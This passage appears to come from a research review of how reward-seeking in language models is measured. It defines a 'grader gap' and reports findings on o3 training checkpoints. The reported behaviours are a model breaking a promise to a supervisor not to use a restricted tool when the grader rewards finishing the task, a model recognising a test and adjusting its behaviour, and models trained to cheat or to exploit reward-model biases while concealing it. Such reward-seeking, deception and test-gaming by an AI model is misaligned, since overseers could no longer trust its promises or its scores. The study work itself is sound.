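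grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards it − rate of *f* when the developer prefers it.

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows the developer. On the constitutive reading of reward, the grader's verdict is the goal, so the gap should be positive. A model that used the verdict only as evidence of what its developer wants should ignore the verdict when it conflicts with the developer's wishes.

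*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In one test of honesty, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. The full paper gives the rates.

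| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader is said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

De Font-Reaulx and Turner both hold that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high reward without representing its grader, but their results suggest that more reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on its grader, at least on some tasks.

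The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models may disbelieve such a statement or take it for a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the stated contrast between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. Reasoning text is also unreliable evidence, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

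They checked the measure on models whose dispositions were known. A version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released another model that could be used for such checks, which was trained to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that it does so.

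None of the other four studies tests its measure on models with known dispositions in this way. Some doubt remains about the trend over training, because the gap would also grow if later versions of o3 absorbed documents about graders more readily than documents about users or developers. The late version's 9 per cent also raises a practical problem, since that model would get an excellent score on an ordinary honesty test, but the score would hold only while its training led it to expect a reward for honesty.
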